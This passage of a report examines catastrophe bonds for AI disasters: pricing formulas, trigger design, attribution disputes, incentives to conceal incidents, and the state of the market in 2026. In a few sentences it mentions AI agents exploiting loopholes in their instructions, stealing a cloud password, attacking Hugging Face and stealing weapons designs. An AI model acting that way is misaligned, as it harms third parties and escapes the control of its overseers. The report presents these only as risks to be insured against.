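They also assume that five large developers would each pay $10 million a year. Dividing the $50 million total by 14% gives about $357 million of cover, and dividing it by 10% gives $500 million. All these inputs are assumptions, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate them.

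Their formula also differs from the market's usual one. Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year* defines the multiple as what investors are paid above interest, divided by the expected loss, so the expected loss isn't added again. By this definition, Jamaica's 2024 bond had a multiple of 4.7, and its 2026 bond had 2.7.

| Assumptions | Annual payment | Cover for $50 million a year |
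|---|---|---|
| Reti and Weil: 2% expected loss, multiple of 4 to 6 | 10% to 14% | $357 million to $500 million |
| The same numbers with the market's definition | 8% to 12% | $417 million to $625 million |
| Reti and Weil's formula with a 5% expected loss | 25% to 35% | $143 million to $200 million |

The expected loss matters far more than the definition. Even $500 million would cover only 0.5% of the losses in a catastrophe that Trout and colleagues discuss, which has $100 billion in direct losses. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At their prices, that would cost developers $300 million to $700 million a year.

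Investors might also demand more than these prices because an AI disaster, unlike most hurricanes, would probably push down the technology shares they own. Reti and Weil reply that investors could hedge by betting against technology stocks. They add that if nobody buys the bonds at plausible prices, the risk may be higher than developers or regulators assume. It could equally be that investors don't understand the trigger.

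### When each developer writes its own trigger

In a rival design, the AI risk bond, the developer chooses the trigger. One bond might cover sustained false answers, and another might cover an agent that exploits loopholes in its instructions. Independent auditors rate the developer's risk management and the trigger, and investors demand a higher return if they find the terms too lenient, too narrow or too vague. The aim is to let triggers change as AI does, without requiring regulators to predict every failure.

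The design comes with a mathematical model. An AI system has an impact Z, which is negative if it does harm. Investors think that Z follows a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution with average μ and spread s. They lose everything if Z falls to a threshold τ or below, which has probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

If τ is −10, μ is 0 and s is 2.5, this probability is 1.8%. If the developer's disclosures make investors less uncertain and reduce s to 2, the probability falls to 0.67%. A developer can therefore lower its costs by making its system safer, which raises μ, or easier to understand, which reduces s. This assumes the disclosures contain no bad news that would lower μ.

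The market sets the return at the point where investors are indifferent between the bond and a safe asset:

(1 − q)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

Here R is what the bond returns per dollar if the trigger doesn't fire, r is what the safe asset returns, and a measures how much investors dislike risk. With a = 1 and r = 1.04, the bond must return about 3.8 percentage points more than the safe asset if the trigger has a 2% chance of firing, and 10.1 points more if the chance is 5%.

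Suppose two developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster. One developer's trigger fires in every disaster, while the other's is so narrow that it fires in only a quarter of them. Investors in the second bond therefore face a 0.5% chance of loss and accept 0.9 percentage points above the safe return. On a $100 million bond, the first developer pays $3.8 million a year above the safe return, and the second pays $0.9 million.

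So even investors who understand both triggers would reward the one that fails to pay victims. They would penalise vague wording only if they feared it might cost them money. The World Bank described this trade-off after Beryl. The auditors' rating could correct this problem only if it measured how many disasters the trigger would miss and someone other than the investors acted on it. A regulator that required $100 million of cover without setting standards for the trigger would encourage developers to buy bonds that almost never pay.

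Investors would also struggle to estimate how often a trigger will fire. If the true chance is 5% a year, the chance of no payout drops below 5% only after 59 years of bonds from one developer, or about 12 years of bonds from five. The developers' models would change many times in those 12 years. The design's auditors certify only that a developer follows good practice, and don't claim to predict failures.

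Trout and colleagues likewise doubt that bond prices would reveal much about AI risk, because developers know far more than investors. They see more promise in a mutual, an insurer owned by the AI companies, like the one US nuclear operators use. Its members would understand one another's technology, and each would lose money if another caused a disaster. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but their report recommends catastrophe bonds as one possible layer of cover.

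### Disputes about the event

"Access to resources" can mean several things. Suppose the threshold is $10 million, and an agent steals a password for a cloud account with a $50 million spending limit but spends nothing. Depending on the definition of access, the agent has gained either $50 million or nothing. A contract could instead count only unauthorised transfers recorded by banks and unauthorised charges billed by cloud companies. Outsiders could check these amounts, but the trigger would miss an agent that stole weapons designs.

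The actuary Xuan You, in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, recommends testing a trigger against plausible events before anyone relies on it, to show where payouts and losses differ. The attack on Hugging Face, the best documented case of agents attacking another company, is an obvious test. The agents probably gained less than $10 million as measured by bank statements or cloud bills, so the trigger would not have been met.

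Attribution is just as difficult. A criminal might use one company's agent, built on another company's model, to attack a third company. The law could settle in advance who is responsible. Trout and colleagues point to the rules for nuclear power, and suggest directing liability for certain AI catastrophes to a single party, which could then recover money from others. Victims would then know whom to sue, but a court would still have to decide whether an AI caused the harm.

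The developer also holds most of the evidence. OpenAI supplied the transcripts for the outside investigation of its own agents, whereas Jamaica's government couldn't alter the hurricane centre's pressure readings. Reti and Weil would require developers to disclose risk measures and accept outside audits. The contract should also require an independent copy of the developer's logs to preserve evidence of particular incidents.

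### Incentives against detection

A payout tied to detection may discourage a developer from looking for harm. Suppose its agent has caused $500 million of damage that nobody has noticed. The bond covers $200 million, and outsiders have a 30% chance of tracing the damage to the developer.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No bond | $500 million | $150 million |
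| Bond pays however the incident comes to light | $300 million | $90 million |
| Bond pays only if the developer reports it | $300 million | $150 million |

In this example, the bond lowers the developer's cost of reporting, but concealment is still cheaper in every case. If concealment also forfeited the cover, the developer would still have to face a further $500 million penalty on discovery for the two choices to cost the same. A risk index that raised the premium after every reported incident would make concealment more attractive again.

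Penalising concealment has a loophole, since a developer that never investigates has nothing to conceal. An auditor could plant harmless test incidents and count how many the developer finds and reports. The contract could then require a minimum detection rate.

Trout and colleagues say there is evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of their own negligence. They propose mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, anonymous reporting of others, and a detailed technical report as a condition of settling any major claim. The report helps only after someone has filed a claim. A parametric trigger based on banks' and cloud companies' records avoids more of the problem because it can fire even if the developer never investigates.

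### The market by October 2026

Nobody appears to have issued a bond that pays when an AI system misbehaves. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) reported in September that even cyber risk had produced no new catastrophe bonds that year in the usual format for large investors. The article treats AI as a future factor. A lawyer who works on catastrophe bonds says in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026), published in October, that sponsors are combining familiar risks rather than introducing new ones.

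The bonds that insurers are considering for AI data centres would mainly cover earthquakes and hurricanes (Singh, *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*). Existing cyber bonds may already expose investors to attacks made with AI. The investment manager Man Group thinks those bonds can cope with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*).

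Developers also face a legal obstacle to sponsoring bonds themselves. Bermuda's special-purpose insurers underpin about 85% of the market's capacity, but You explains that these insurers can sell only reinsurance, mostly to highly rated insurers and government pools. An AI developer would normally need an insurer to act as an intermediary. In January 2026, Bermuda's regulator proposed a new class of insurer that could sell parametric cover directly to companies.

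Investors have begun to accept catastrophe bonds that cover deliberate human acts. In July 2026, Artemis reported the first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States, a $67.5 million bond for the insurer AXA XL. The same $67.5 million also covers US storms.
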